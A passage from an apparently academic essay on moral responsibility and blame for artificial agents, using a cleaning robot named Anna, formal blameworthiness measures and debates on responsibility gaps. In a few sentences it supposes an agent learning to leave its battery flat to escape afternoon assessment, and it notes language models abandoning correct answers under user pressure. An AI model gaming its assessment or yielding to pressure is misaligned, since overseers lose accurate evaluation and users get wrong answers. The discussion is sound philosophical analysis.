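db(a, a′) = δ(a, a′) × (N − max(c(a′) − c(a), 0)) / N

Here c(a) is the expected cost of action a, such as effort or danger, and N is a number larger than any of the costs. A larger N makes costs matter less, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say the choice of N is somewhat subjective. The degree of blameworthiness of a for φ is the highest value of db(a, a′) over all alternatives a′.

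They include costs because of cases like this one. Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and he did nothing. His inaction raised the probability of Tom's death from 0 to 1, but we don't usually blame people for failing to make such a sacrifice.

To apply the definition to Anna, suppose her designers estimate that the plants have a 0.3 chance of staying dry if she tries to water them. They are certain to stay dry if she does nothing, so δ is 0.7. With N set at 10, her degree of blameworthiness for doing nothing depends on the cost of trying.

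| Extra cost of trying | Calculation | Degree of blameworthiness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7 × 10/10 | 0.7 |
| 2 (some battery power) | 0.7 × 8/10 | 0.56 |
| 9 (serious damage to Anna) | 0.7 × 1/10 | 0.07 |

What Ben actually does does not affect these figures. If he would have blocked Anna anyway, she is not passively responsible for the dry plants, but her degree of blameworthiness is the same. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe their measure as purely prospective because it depends on beliefs held before the action. They use a separate definition to decide what caused the outcome, and they treat causation, blameworthiness and intention as the three components of moral responsibility.

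The probabilities used to judge an agent can differ from the agent's own. Someone who drives after several beers may sincerely think an accident is unlikely, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner would judge him by the probabilities a person should have had. A lawyer might judge the doctor who did not know that his drug was dangerous in the same way. Anna, similarly, could have checked a camera to see which wing Ben was in. She had a weak excuse for not looking, but a supervisor using this definition can still judge her by what the camera would have shown, although somebody has to decide what she ought to have checked.

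The definition also distinguishes the careful lorry driver from the speeding one. In the earlier example, the careful driver had a 1 in 10 million chance of killing a child and the speeding driver 1 in 100,000. If we ignore costs and compare both with staying at the depot, speeding is a hundred times as blameworthy as driving carefully, but its degree of blameworthiness is still only 0.00001. The measure depends on how much more likely the action made the outcome, not on how bad the outcome was, so the speeding driver would get the same figure for an equal chance of scratching a parked car.

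Blame is harder to assign in groups. If each of the three men pushing the car is certain that the other two will push, each has a degree of blameworthiness of 0, because holding back would not save the car. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a similar case in which fishermen overfish until the stocks collapse. Each fisherman is less blameworthy the more confident he is that the others will overfish, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find it "somewhat disconcerting" that the individual degrees can be so low. If the fishermen are treated as a single agent, their degree is close to 1. Chockler and Halpern's measures might help divide the group's blame among its members, but Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner leave the details to further research.

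Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept a similar result for one person acting alone. In an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Jones poisons Smith, but if he had not, Black would have persuaded him to shoot Smith instead. If Black was certain to succeed, Jones's degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, although he meant to kill Smith and did. They find this reasonable and point out that such certainty is unrealistic. Frankfurt used cases of this kind to argue that people can be responsible for what they could not have avoided. Anyone he persuades will think that a measure based only on what the agent could have changed is incomplete.

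Part of what is missing is intention. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if it would not have acted as it did had the action made no difference to that outcome. The bystander who diverts the runaway tram has a degree of blameworthiness of 1 for the death of the man on the side track, but she does not intend it, since she would have diverted the tram even if he had been sure to survive. Similarly, Rob has a degree of 1 for Adam's lack of a toy but does not intend it. Blameworthiness here concerns a single outcome and does not mean that the agent acted wrongly overall.

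These definitions require only a set of options, some probabilities and a measure of how good the results are. A chess program has all three, so we could calculate its degree of blameworthiness for losing its queen. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner set aside the debate about free will and assume that agents always have choices. Their degree of blameworthiness measures how much blame a choice would merit if the agent were a proper target of blame, but it cannot establish that a chess program or a cleaning robot is a proper target.

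### Standing, excuses and exemptions

Blame can be inappropriate because of who is doing the blaming. A supervisor who told Ben to get in Anna's way can hardly blame her for the dry plants, and neither can one who neglects the same plants whenever it is his turn. Philosophers say that such people lack the standing to blame. Their faults don't make Anna's conduct any better, and someone without those faults might still be entitled to blame her.

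Whether an agent can be blamed depends on what kind of agent it is. Peter Strawson's lecture "Freedom and Resentment" (1962) is the usual starting point. Strawson observed that resentment and gratitude respond to the goodwill, ill will or indifference that people show us. We set resentment aside for two kinds of reason. If a person acted in ignorance or was pushed, we stop resenting the act but still see him as someone we could resent. If he is a small child or severely mentally ill, we take what Strawson called the objective attitude, and think about how to manage, treat or train him.

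Philosophers now call reasons of the first kind excuses and those of the second kind exemptions. The reasons in the Anna paper are all excuses, because each concerns one choice on one day. If machines are exempt, Anna is not to blame even when she stays on her charger all day without an excuse.

The argument for exempting machines has the following form:

1. Blame is appropriate only for an agent that has capacity C.
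2. Artificial agents lack C.
3. Therefore it is never appropriate to blame an artificial agent.

The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on what C is. Some candidates make the second premise easy to defend but the first doubtful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people disagree about whether moral responsibility requires free will and whether only humans can have it.

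### Suffering and feeling

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines a military aircraft, directed by an advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers it knows are trying to surrender. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden, or wanted revenge for robots the enemy had destroyed. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow thinks we cannot hold the aircraft responsible, because we would have to be able to punish it, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished. If a machine could suffer, it would deserve as much protection as the soldiers it was meant to replace, so there would be little moral advantage in sending it. Cogley, in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, discusses the broader worry that neither the machine nor any human could appropriately be punished. He calls it the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection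 and credits Sparrow with its fullest version.

Blame does not always depend on the possibility of punishment. We blame tyrants who died unpunished centuries ago. Sparrow could reply that they were able to suffer when they committed their crimes. Companies are a better counterexample, because they have never been able to suffer. Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, points out that we punish companies with fines, although it is implausible that a company responds to a fine as a guilty person should.

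However, a fine may work only as a deterrent. Tigard acknowledges the objection that consequence-based accounts of punishment do not fully explain moral blame and may fail to distinguish wrongdoers from other people. For example, fining an innocent company might deter its competitors as effectively as fining a guilty one.

A penalty would achieve little with Anna, because she is the wrong kind of target for one. Suppose the supervisor locks her in a cupboard for a day because the plants are dry. The next morning she has the same value base and chooses the same strategy. Her designers could add the value "Anna is never locked up", and she would then water the plants to stay out of the cupboard. But they could have achieved this more directly by giving the plants a higher priority.

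Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that blame requires sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person but has no experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity and betray its friends as people do, without feeling any empathy or guilt. Véliz thinks algorithms resemble moral zombies in some of what they do. Her argument has three steps:

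1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent has to know from experience what pain is like.
2. An agent that feels nothing cannot value anything, because nothing matters to it.
3. An agent that values nothing cannot act for moral reasons, and so cannot be morally responsible.

Véliz says that for an algorithm without feelings, values are at most items on a list, perhaps with a numerical weight for each. A value base is such a list, though it uses levels instead of weights. She also rejects the third step on Moor's scale, explicit ethical agents, which includes the Toulouse robots. She thinks a machine would have to be sentient to identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately, so every explicit ethical agent would also have to be a fully ethical agent.

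Her first step is plausible for torture but less so for other wrongs. Breaking a promise to a dead friend causes no pain, and it isn't clear how having felt pain would help someone understand why this is wrong. The second step is more general, since an agent to which nothing matters would not care about promises either, but it depends on what "mattering" means. If it means feeling good or bad about how things turn out, then by definition nothing matters to machines without feelings, and critics can ask why blame requires feelings. Some things already matter to some machines if it means consistently pursuing something and giving up other things for its sake.

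Véliz admits she can't prove that algorithms feel nothing, any more than she can prove it of rocks. She puts the burden of proof on anyone who says algorithms do feel. Even if she is right about the burden, her second premise remains open to revision, whereas an argument from the nature of computers would settle the matter permanently.

### Intentions and origins

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in "Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents" (2006) that computer systems are not moral agents because an action in the full sense begins with the agent's own intention to act, and computer systems have no such mental states. She accepted that they are more than neutral tools, since designers build purposes into them and those purposes affect what people do. But she held that those purposes come from the people who make and use the systems.

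The formal definition of intention is much less demanding. Under it, Anna intends the plants to be watered because she would do something else if watering had no effect on them. Johnson would say this describes what the designers intended Anna to bring about.

A designer's intentions don't explain everything a machine does. Anna's designers wanted a clean shopping centre, but they never intended her to work in the east wing last Tuesday. A chess program often makes moves its programmers did not foresee and could not have found themselves. Unforeseen behaviour alone doesn't show that a machine has intentions, since the maker of a roulette wheel doesn't choose where the ball lands either. But the chess program's moves, unlike the wheel's spins, serve a goal in many different positions, so attributing that goal to the program helps us predict what it will do.

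Companies raise the same problem. In Pettit's example of the three workers, every worker opposes the pay cut, but the group's voting rules commit it to accepting one. Christian List's "Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence" (2021) compares groups with artificial systems, noting that both can be goal-directed agents without being human. List tentatively defends the view that some artificial systems could be responsible moral agents, as some companies are. List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) sets out three conditions for holding an agent responsible, none of which refers to feelings or to what the agent is made of. The agent must face a choice between better and worse options, be able to understand and judge those options in moral terms, and have control over which one it takes.

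Anna meets the first condition, and she meets the third when Ben does not interfere. She meets the second at most partly, because she can rank her options by the value base but cannot assess whether the ranking is right.

Companies differ from machines in that their decisions come from people who feel, understand and can object. If a company's board ignores a safety warning, someone on the board could have seen why the warning mattered. A critic can therefore argue that a company is fit to be blamed because its members are, and that a machine has no such members. The comparison with companies does show that an agent can have aims that none of its makers has, but it gives less support to the claim that an agent can understand morality when none of its parts does.

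Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä raise a different objection in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019). They argue that even if machines were agents with the control and knowledge that responsibility requires, they would not be fit to be held responsible, because of how they got their values. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele's comparison of two professors. Ann works very hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth had other interests until her dean had her secretly brainwashed overnight to share Ann's values. The two now think and act alike, but Beth does not seem responsible for what her implanted values make her do. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that a robot's values are implanted too.

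One reply is that nobody chooses their genes or their upbringing. Mele answers that brainwashing bypasses a person's ability to examine and revise her values, whereas an ordinary upbringing helps to develop that ability. This answer works well for Beth, whose values the dean overrode. It is less clear for a new robot, which had no earlier values to override and in that respect is more like a newborn child than like Beth.

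Whether an agent can later change its values may therefore matter more than where they came from. Founders also engineer a company when they write its statement of purpose, but its members can later change it. A robot that could examine its initial values and reject some of them for good reasons could more plausibly be held responsible than one that could not. Anna cannot do this because her planner takes the value base as given.

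### Acting for reasons

In 2015, Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that autonomous weapons could not act for the right reasons, even if they made no mistakes. They imagined a racist who joins the army because he wants to kill people of a certain ethnicity. His country's cause happens to be just, and he follows the rules of war. Something is still wrong with what he does, because he doesn't do it for the reasons that justify it. They thought a machine would have a similar defect, since it cannot act for moral reasons at all.

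Their conclusion was about whether to use such weapons, and it doesn't carry over directly to blame. The racist soldier acts for bad reasons, and we blame him for them. If a machine acts for no reasons, it has no motives, good or bad. That would make it more like a landmine, which we might wish nobody had laid but would not blame.

Véliz uses the example of a robot that offers to carry someone's shopping to illustrate the difference between acting for a reason and following an instruction. A person might offer because the shopper's arms ache. The robot follows an instruction to offer when it detects a heavy load, and has no desire to relieve anyone. She also describes algorithms that help low-quality private colleges in the United States find customers, partly by looking for people in poor areas who have clicked on advertisements for payday loans. Such an algorithm may be very good at finding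 these people, but it cannot consider whether anyone should be looking for them.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects the arguments of both Sparrow and Purves and his colleagues, arguing that they depend on the incoherent idea of a machine that makes genuine decisions but is not responsible for them. This is a good objection to Sparrow's example of an aircraft that has reasons, beliefs and perhaps a desire for revenge. If the aircraft really decided to kill the prisoners out of revenge, it is odd to say that it isn't responsible. But the objection doesn't show that any machine is blameworthy, because one can avoid the incoherence by denying that the machine makes genuine decisions.

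A requirement to act for moral reasons must also not be so strict that people fail it. Tigard observes that, according to recent work on unconscious bias, very few of us seem to be moral agents in the most robust sense. An employer may sincerely believe she judged two applicants on merit when she was reacting to their names. We hold her responsible anyway, perhaps because she could come to recognise the bias and correct it. This suggests requiring only that an agent can recognise moral reasons when someone points them out and change what it does because of them.

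### Lesser kinds of responsibility

Another way to resist the argument is to say that blame is only one of several responses, and that a machine may be fit for some of the others. Floridi and Sanders took this approach in 2004. They called it "mind-less morality", and in it an agent without a mind can be accountable though not responsible. One of their examples was a dog that finds missing people. The dog thinks it is playing a game, but it is still the source of something good. When an artificial agent does harm, they suggested that people could modify, disconnect or delete it.

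Letras Libres (2023) explains Floridi and Sanders's idea of accountability as an obligation to answer for consequences without full moral responsibility. That sounds more demanding than their own definition, which only requires the agent to be the source of the good or evil. A dog can meet that definition even though it cannot answer for anything. Véliz objects that tornadoes also act without human help, which does not show that they are agents. Floridi and Sanders require more than acting without human help, including the ability to adapt, but accountability in their sense is still closer to causal responsibility than to blame. Modifying or disconnecting a dangerous machine makes sense even if it is not a moral agent.

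David Shoemaker's *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015) divides responsibility into three kinds, each with its own typical responses. He developed the account for people on the edges of ordinary moral life, such as those with psychopathy or dementia. The last column applies the account to Anna.

| Kind of responsibility | What it concerns | Typical response | Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributability | the character an action expresses | admiration or disdain | only if a ranking of values can count as a character |
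| Answerability | the agent's judgment that one option was better than another | approval or disapproval | in part, since she can report why one strategy ranked above another |
| Accountability | the agent's regard for other people | gratitude or anger | no, since she has no attitude to other people |

Tigard uses accounts of this kind to argue that people could hold artificial systems responsible in some ways. He starts from the practice of holding others responsible rather than the capacities that would make someone responsible, and he does not try to show that machines are agents in the full sense. On this view, what matters is which of our responses to machines make sense and serve a purpose. For example, users might correct or sanction a system that can learn from it. He adds that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than people.

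He acknowledges that this will differ from the robust responsibility we attribute to people. This matters because the argument for exempting machines was about blame in the robust sense. Printers are not fit to be blamed just because people swear at them, even if swearing may make people feel better. Anyone who starts from our practices therefore needs a way to tell sensible responses from merely common ones. For anger or resentment, that probably means asking again what the target is capable of.

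### Children, psychopaths and companies

We can test the proposed capacities on agents whose fitness to be blamed people have argued about for much longer.

| | Young child | Psychopath | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can suffer and feel | yes | yes | not as a company |
| Has intentions of its own | yes | yes | disputed |
| Has values that nobody engineered | yes | yes | no |
| Can act for moral reasons | to some extent | disputed | through its members |
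| Do people blame it? | mildly, if at all | often, but disputed | yes |

A four-year-old who throws a toy at her brother can suffer, has intentions and has not been engineered by anyone, but we don't blame her as we would an adult because she lacks a developed grasp of why hurting people is wrong. Giving a machine feelings, intentions and an unengineered past would therefore not be enough to make it blameworthy in the way an adult is. This is consistent with Sparrow, Johnson and Véliz, who each claim only that the capacity they identify is necessary.

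We do tell the child off, partly to help her acquire that understanding. Treating her as slightly more responsible than she is may make her more responsible later. Telling Anna off would have no such effect, because her planner does not change in response to criticism. A machine that learned from correction would be more like the child. But people also train dogs with rewards, so training the machine would resemble blame only if it came to understand the reasons for the correction.

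Psychopaths usually know that other people consider an act wrong, but they have little empathy and may not see why anyone else's pain should count as a reason for them. They are sentient, so sentience does not guarantee the moral understanding that Véliz wants it to provide. Shoemaker thinks that we can attribute cruelty to psychopaths and despise them for it, but that they are not accountable in the sense that makes anger appropriate. Others hold psychopaths fully responsible because they know the rules and could have followed them.

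Like the psychopath, Anna follows rules without grasping their point. But a psychopath who hurts someone for fun shows contempt for the victim, whereas Anna shows neither contempt nor concern when she leaves a floor wet and a customer slips. There is therefore less basis for blaming her, even in the reduced sense that Shoemaker allows.

Companies are the hardest case for anyone who wants C to be sentience or the capacity to suffer. People blame an oil company for a spill, and may go on blaming it after everyone involved has left. A defender of these requirements can reply that blaming the company is shorthand for blaming certain people in it. But in Pettit's example it may have been reasonable for all the workers to vote as they did, and there would then be nobody to blame. It seems more convincing to reply that a company has its members' capacities when they act for it. This reply keeps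 the link between blame and moral understanding, and exempts any machine that has no such understanding from another source.

The capacity to act for moral reasons fits our practice of blaming better than the others in the table. It explains why we blame adults more than children, why people disagree about psychopaths, and why it seems more fitting to blame a company with conscientious staff than a roulette wheel. It also explains why Anna is exempt from blame without assuming that every possible machine must be exempt. Véliz may still be right that only a sentient being could have this capacity, but that claim needs a separate argument.

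### Agents built on language models

Véliz wrote in 2021 that we can only program an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. That is true of Anna, but less clearly true of an agent built on a language model. Suppose such an agent is about to delete a folder, and a user tells it that the folder contains the only copy of a student's thesis. The agent may stop and cite the thesis as its reason, although no programmer wrote a rule about theses. Véliz could reply that the thesis still doesn't matter to the agent. She would then be relying on the agent's lack of feeling, because the contrast between persuading and programming no longer settles the question.

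An agent can also react to the wording of an argument without understanding the reason it gives. Language models sometimes abandon a correct answer because a user keeps insisting that it is wrong. To check for this, researchers could give an agent good and bad arguments for the same conclusion and see whether only the good ones change what it does. They could also word one argument in several ways, or give no argument and see whether the agent notices on its own that a different folder contains someone's only copy. An agent that passed these tests would meet the modest requirement better than Anna does, and perhaps better than some people. It might still be unclear whether the agent was responding to the student's interests or had learned what considerate people usually do.

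Recent work also gives reason to doubt Johnson's claim about intentions. In "AI Wellbeing" (2025), Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that a wide range of theories of the mind imply that some existing artificial systems have beliefs and desires. Their main examples are language agents, which store their goals, plans and observations as text and use that text when deciding what to do. If those theories are right, such an agent's intention to delete a folder is its own, not just its designer's. Johnson could answer that the stored text has meaning only because people wrote the language it uses. But people also learn their language from others and still have intentions of their own.

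Hakli and Mäkelä's objection may be stronger for these agents than for simpler ones. Developers often choose a model's character and train it until it behaves accordingly. The model can criticise that character if a user asks it to, but training has also shaped the standards it uses to do so. Parents shape their children's standards too, but developers can test thousands of versions of a model and keep the one that gives the best answers, which gives them more control than parents have. The developer would also have poor standing to blame the agent for a fault that the developer's training produced, though a user who lost a thesis because of that fault would not have this problem.

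The user would still need to decide what to blame. The same trained model may be running in thousands of separate sessions, only one of which deleted the folder. Blaming the model would also blame sessions that did nothing wrong, but the session that deleted the folder may already have ended, and a new one will not remember the deletion unless the designers have given it that memory. A new session could read the log and apologise, but it would know about the deletion only as any other reader of the log would. Companies avoid this difficulty because their officers and records carry over from one year to the next, so someone can answer for an old decision and change the policy behind it. A language agent whose memory and plans carried over between sessions would be closer to a company in this respect.

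## What follows if the agent cannot be blamed

If the case for exempting machines succeeds, nobody can appropriately blame Anna, but she can still work out which violations she could have prevented, because passive responsibility does not require her to be a proper target of blame. She may have less reason to care about that responsibility than a person would, though. People who refuse to kill one person to save five often say that they could not live with having done it. Anna has no such concern, so her designers need some other reason to make her base her choices on what she would be responsible for. And if she does harm, somebody else will have to answer for it.

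### Whether moral constraints bind a robot

Many people accept moral constraints, which are rules against certain acts even when those acts would have better results. Constraints are usually agent-relative, meaning that each agent must avoid breaking the rule herself. A constraint against killing forbids a doctor from killing one patient even if this would prevent two murders by other people. In the notation for values, any killing violates G ¬killed, but only a killing by the robot violates G ¬killed_by_robot.

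In "When Robots Should Do the Wrong Thing" (2017), the philosophers Brian Talbot, Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves argue that constraints do not apply to robots. In outline, their argument is:

1. Moral constraints apply only to moral agents.
2. Robots are not moral agents.
3. So moral constraints do not apply to what robots do.
4. Without constraints, we can judge what a robot does only by how good the results are.
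5. So a robot should do whatever has the best results, even where a person would be wrong to do the same.

They do not conclude that building such robots is permissible. *Robot Ethics 2.0*, a review in The Philosophers' Magazine of the book containing the chapter, explains that the builders are moral agents and may be wrong to create them.

The second premise depends on which capacities philosophers think blame requires. In *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, Francis and Karhu (2023) accept this premise for the machines we can build today, which have no welfare and cannot respond to duties. It might not hold for later machines.

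Whether the first premise is true depends on what constraints are for. If they exist to keep an agent from becoming a killer, they have no point for something that cannot be guilty. But they may exist to protect the victim. In the trolley problem, the man on the side track may have a right that nobody kill him to save the five others. Such rights are claims against agents, so a boulder that crushes him does not violate them. A robot isn't an agent either, but its designer decided in advance that it would kill a person in his position, and he has a claim against the designer. On this view, the premise is still true of the robot, but the constraint applies to its designer.

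The fourth premise is the weakest. Consequentialism, the theory that we should always do what has the best results, is also a theory about what agents ought to do. If robots are not agents, they have no more duty to produce good results than to respect constraints. Francis and Karhu consider a different sense of "ought", from the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a toaster ought to toast bread because a toaster that doesn't is defective. In that sense, a weapon ought to fire whenever an authorised person tells it to, even at an innocent civilian, so this "ought" gives no moral guidance.

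The conclusion is then only that it would be *better* if the robot did whatever had the best results. In the same sense, it is better for a falling boulder to hit one person than five. Such judgments can guide what we hope will happen, but they don't settle what designers may program a robot to do.

The formal theory doesn't settle that either. Suppose a robot stands at the switch in the trolley problem, and its value base has six equally important values, one for each person's survival. Diverting the tram satisfies five of them and doing nothing satisfies one, so a robot that minimises regret diverts the tram. If its designers add "this robot never kills anyone" at a higher level, it does not divert the tram. The designers might add this value because they think *they* would wrong the man on the side track by building a robot that would kill him.

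### What designers may program

Francis and Karhu reject what they call the Reduction to Acts Thesis, the view that designers may program a machine to do exactly what an impartial person could permissibly do in its place. Someone who programs a car to brake sharply gives it a disposition, which may operate many times or never, rather than causing it to brake once.

Talbot and his colleagues used this uncertainty to argue that building a consequentialist robot is sometimes permissible. According to Francis and Karhu, Talbot's group suggests that as a harm becomes less likely, the constraint against it may weaken more than proportionally, while the reason to provide a benefit weakens only in proportion to the benefit's probability. It might then be wrong to kill one person to cure a billion headaches, but permissible to impose a 0.01% chance of death for a 0.01% chance of curing them. Designers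 could therefore program a car to make the first trade if it would very rarely have the chance.

Francis and Karhu find it surprising that reasons against harming should have a different structure from reasons to benefit. They also point out that the argument works best for someone who programs a single car. If each car has a 0.01% chance of meeting the situation and a company sells 100,000 of them, the chance that none ever meets it is

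0.9999¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0045%

so the company can be almost certain that its program will kill somebody. A defender could reply that each pedestrian's own risk is still small. That reply appeals to what each person could accept in advance, and Francis and Karhu's own argument develops this idea.

Three unconscious patients, Ali, Bianca and Annabelle, have blood types A, B and AB. Their disease will reach one of three equally likely stages, the same one for all of them. A medical robot can then give a drug to all three or to none.

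| Stage the disease reaches | Only survivor without the drug | Only death with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ali | Ali |
| B | Bianca | Bianca |
| AB | Annabelle | Annabelle |

A human operator who knows that the disease has reached stage A would have to kill Ali, who would otherwise live, to save the other two. Most people would balk at this. But someone who programs the robot before the disease progresses does not know who will die. Programming it to give the drug lowers each patient's chance of death from 2/3 to 1/3, and Francis and Karhu think this is permissible. If they are right, it is permissible for designers to program a machine to do something that a human operator should not do.

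An opponent can appeal to a principle that Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve call full information, which is that if we know we would rank one option above another however the uncertainty turned out, we should rank it higher now. We would judge that giving the drug was wrong whatever stage the disease reaches, so by this principle we should judge now that programming the robot to give it is wrong.

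Francis and Karhu reply that this principle conflicts with other common moral judgments. Many people think preventing one death matters more than preventing any number of headaches. Delivering aspirin adds traffic, which is bound to kill a few people. If we knew exactly who would die, we would therefore have to stop the deliveries, yet few people think we should.

They also imagine replacing the drug with three drugs that each affect only one patient. An operator who doesn't know the stage should surely give Ali his drug, since it halves his risk and affects nobody else. The same is true of Bianca and Annabelle. But giving all three drugs has the same effects as giving the original one.

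This argument is strong when everyone has the same chance of being harmed or saved. It would not justify programming cars to protect their passengers at the expense of pedestrians, because some people walk everywhere and would bear the risk without the benefit. Where the argument applies, it counts against adding "this robot never kills anyone" at the top of the value base. The medical robot would then withhold a drug that every patient had reason to want in advance.

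Francis and Karhu's other argument concerns programs that people can inspect. Suppose a police department announces that its robots will respond to any hostage-taking with lethal force, even though this would kill the hostages. If the announcement deters every kidnapper, nobody dies. A human officer facing an actual kidnapping could not permissibly order such an attack.

An agent that minimised its responsibility by Parker and colleagues' definitions would not adopt this policy by itself. Negotiating does better than attacking if someone takes hostages and equally well if nobody does, so it dominates attacking. This comparison holds the kidnappers' behaviour fixed, so it leaves out the effect of the announcement. To include that effect, designers would have to treat publishing the program as an earlier action, taken by the department rather than the robot, to which kidnappers can respond.

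### Clean hands

Critics of moral constraints sometimes say that a person who lets five people die to avoid killing one puts keeping her hands clean ahead of their lives. A similar objection applies to an agent that minimises its responsibility, because it may seem to care more about its record than about the people affected. Anna has no self-regarding motives to criticise, but her choices might still be worse for people than they would be if she planned without considering her responsibility.

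The objection would succeed against an agent that minimised only active responsibility. Suppose a swimmer is drowning, and either a rescue robot or a lifeguard could save him. If the robot stays on the beach, it does not guarantee his death, because the lifeguard might save him. The robot therefore bears no active responsibility, even if he drowns.

Passive responsibility also covers failures to prevent harm, so the robot is passively responsible if the lifeguard does nothing and the swimmer drowns. More generally, when the other agents can behave in only one way, the strategy that minimises the agent's responsibility produces the best history the agent can achieve. In that case, the agent cannot reduce its responsibility at people's expense, provided that its values describe what matters to them.

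This reply does not cover harm that would happen anyway. Suppose a robot's designers have told it that two men are certain to push a car off a cliff. The men can do this without the robot's help, so the robot bears no passive responsibility if it joins in. An agent that cared only about results would also see no reason not to join in.

The problem is worse when the agents are copies of one another. Suppose three robots run the same program, and each correctly predicts that the others will push. None of them is passively responsible for the car's fall, but their designer is, because she could have stopped all three by changing the program. The value "this robot never helps to push a car off a cliff" would solve the problem, because it would go into every copy. An agent-relative value can therefore be useful even in a machine that has no moral record to protect.

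An agent may also reduce its responsibility by limiting its options before anyone begins to assess it. Suppose Anna's supervisor assesses her work only from noon. In the morning Anna can charge her battery or leave it flat, and in the afternoon Ben will be in one of the two wings.

| Anna's choice | Tasks done if Ben is in the west wing | Tasks done if Ben is in the east wing | Largest regret, assessed from noon | Largest regret, assessed over the whole day |
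|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge, then work in the east wing | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Charge, then work in the west wing | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Leave the battery flat | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

With a flat battery, Anna can do nothing after noon, so she could not have prevented anything assessed that afternoon. If she planned from the morning by the rule in the Anna paper, she would charge her battery, because leaving it flat has the largest regret over the whole day. But an agent trained by trial and error to score well each afternoon could learn to leave its battery flat.

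A driver may be too drunk to brake in time, but we hold him responsible because he could have decided earlier not to drink. Philosophers call this tracing. A supervisor can trace Anna's failure in a similar way by moving the start of the assessment back to the morning. But if the battery was too small to last a full afternoon even when charged, nothing she did at any time would have helped, and only the people who chose the battery could have prevented the failure.

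### Responsibility gaps

Tracing a failure back to the people who made a machine works less well if the machine has since learned to behave in ways they could not foresee. Andreas Matthias raised this problem in "The responsibility gap" (2004). He argued roughly as follows:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if he can know how it will behave and has enough control over it.
2. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may follow rules that nobody wrote and nobody can predict.
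3. So neither its manufacturer nor its operator is responsible for some of what it does.
4. The machine isn't responsible either.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody will be responsible in the traditional sense.

The gap he describes is in blame, not causal responsibility. If we treat a robot as a mechanism instead of an agent, its program becomes one of the rules by which the world works, and the only agents left are people. If nothing happens by chance, Parker and colleagues' theorem about contributors then implies that at least one person contributed to any harm that people could together have avoided. But none of the contributors may have known enough, or had enough control, to deserve blame.

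John Danaher identified a related problem in "Robots, law and the retribution gap" (2016). When someone causes serious harm, people want a wrongdoer to suffer for it. As robots cause more harm, people will look for someone to punish, but the robot will not be a fit target and its makers often won't deserve punishment either. Compensation cannot close this gap, because a law can require a manufacturer to pay for every injury its robots cause even when the manufacturer wasn't careless and doesn't deserve punishment.

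Danaher warned that people might find scapegoats or lose confidence in the law. He also saw an opportunity for opponents of retributive punishment, since harm by robots might persuade others to give up retribution. His argument depends partly on psychology, because a retribution gap exists only if people still want retribution when a machine did the harm.

Others deny that there is a gap, or that it matters. Daniel Tigard, in "There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap" (2021), argues that practices of holding others responsible are flexible enough to cover new technologies. Peter Königs, in "Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps" (2022), asks those who claim such gaps exist to say more precisely when one occurs and why it would be bad.

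A simpler reply to Matthias is that a manufacturer can know that a machine is unpredictable without knowing what it will do. We blame the owner of an aggressive dog for letting it loose in a playground, even though he cannot predict whom it will bite. Someone who releases an unpredictable machine without adequate tests may likewise deserve blame. If the makers took every reasonable precaution and the machine still killed somebody, nobody would be to blame, but the same is true in the case of the careful lorry driver.

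I find it hard to see—

a defender of the gap might say—why an attack that a machine planned step by step should count as an accident. A lorry's brakes do not look for another way to hit someone when the first way fails. This is the best reason to think that learning machines raise a new problem. But it shows only that the harm looks like something a wrongdoer would do. It does not follow that a wrongdoer must exist, any more than it does when a fox kills a farmer's hens.

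In another proposal, from 2015, Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens suggested that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility, before a military robot is deployed, for what it does. Victims would then have someone to address, and that person would have a strong reason to insist on tests. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone deserve it, so the proposal does less to close Danaher's gap.

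Blaming the machine could shield the people behind it. Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant warned in 2017 that if the law treated machines as persons, people could use them to avoid liability. A company could assign its riskiest work to a machine that owned nothing and could not suffer. People can also be blamed unfairly. Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over the system.

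Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, separates responsibility from accountability, which these arguments often combine. She calls an agent responsible if it is in charge or causes a result, and accountable if it is answerable, blameworthy or liable. (Floridi and Sanders use "accountable" for something closer to her "responsible".) A machine that decides for itself can then be responsible without being accountable. She contrasts this with chief executives who have claimed to be accountable for a company's decisions but not responsible for possible fraud.

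### How people divide the blame

Experiments can test whether people blame machines, and whether doing so leads them to blame other people less. They cannot show who deserves blame.

In "Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour", Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied how honestly people act when they delegate a task to a machine. Across 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, the main task was to report the roll of a die, with higher numbers earning more money. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the roll themselves. When they could delegate the report by telling a machine how far to favour profit over accuracy, only 12% to 16% were honest. This interface let people profit from a lie without stating one. The result supports the worry about shielding, although the researchers measured cheating rather than blame.

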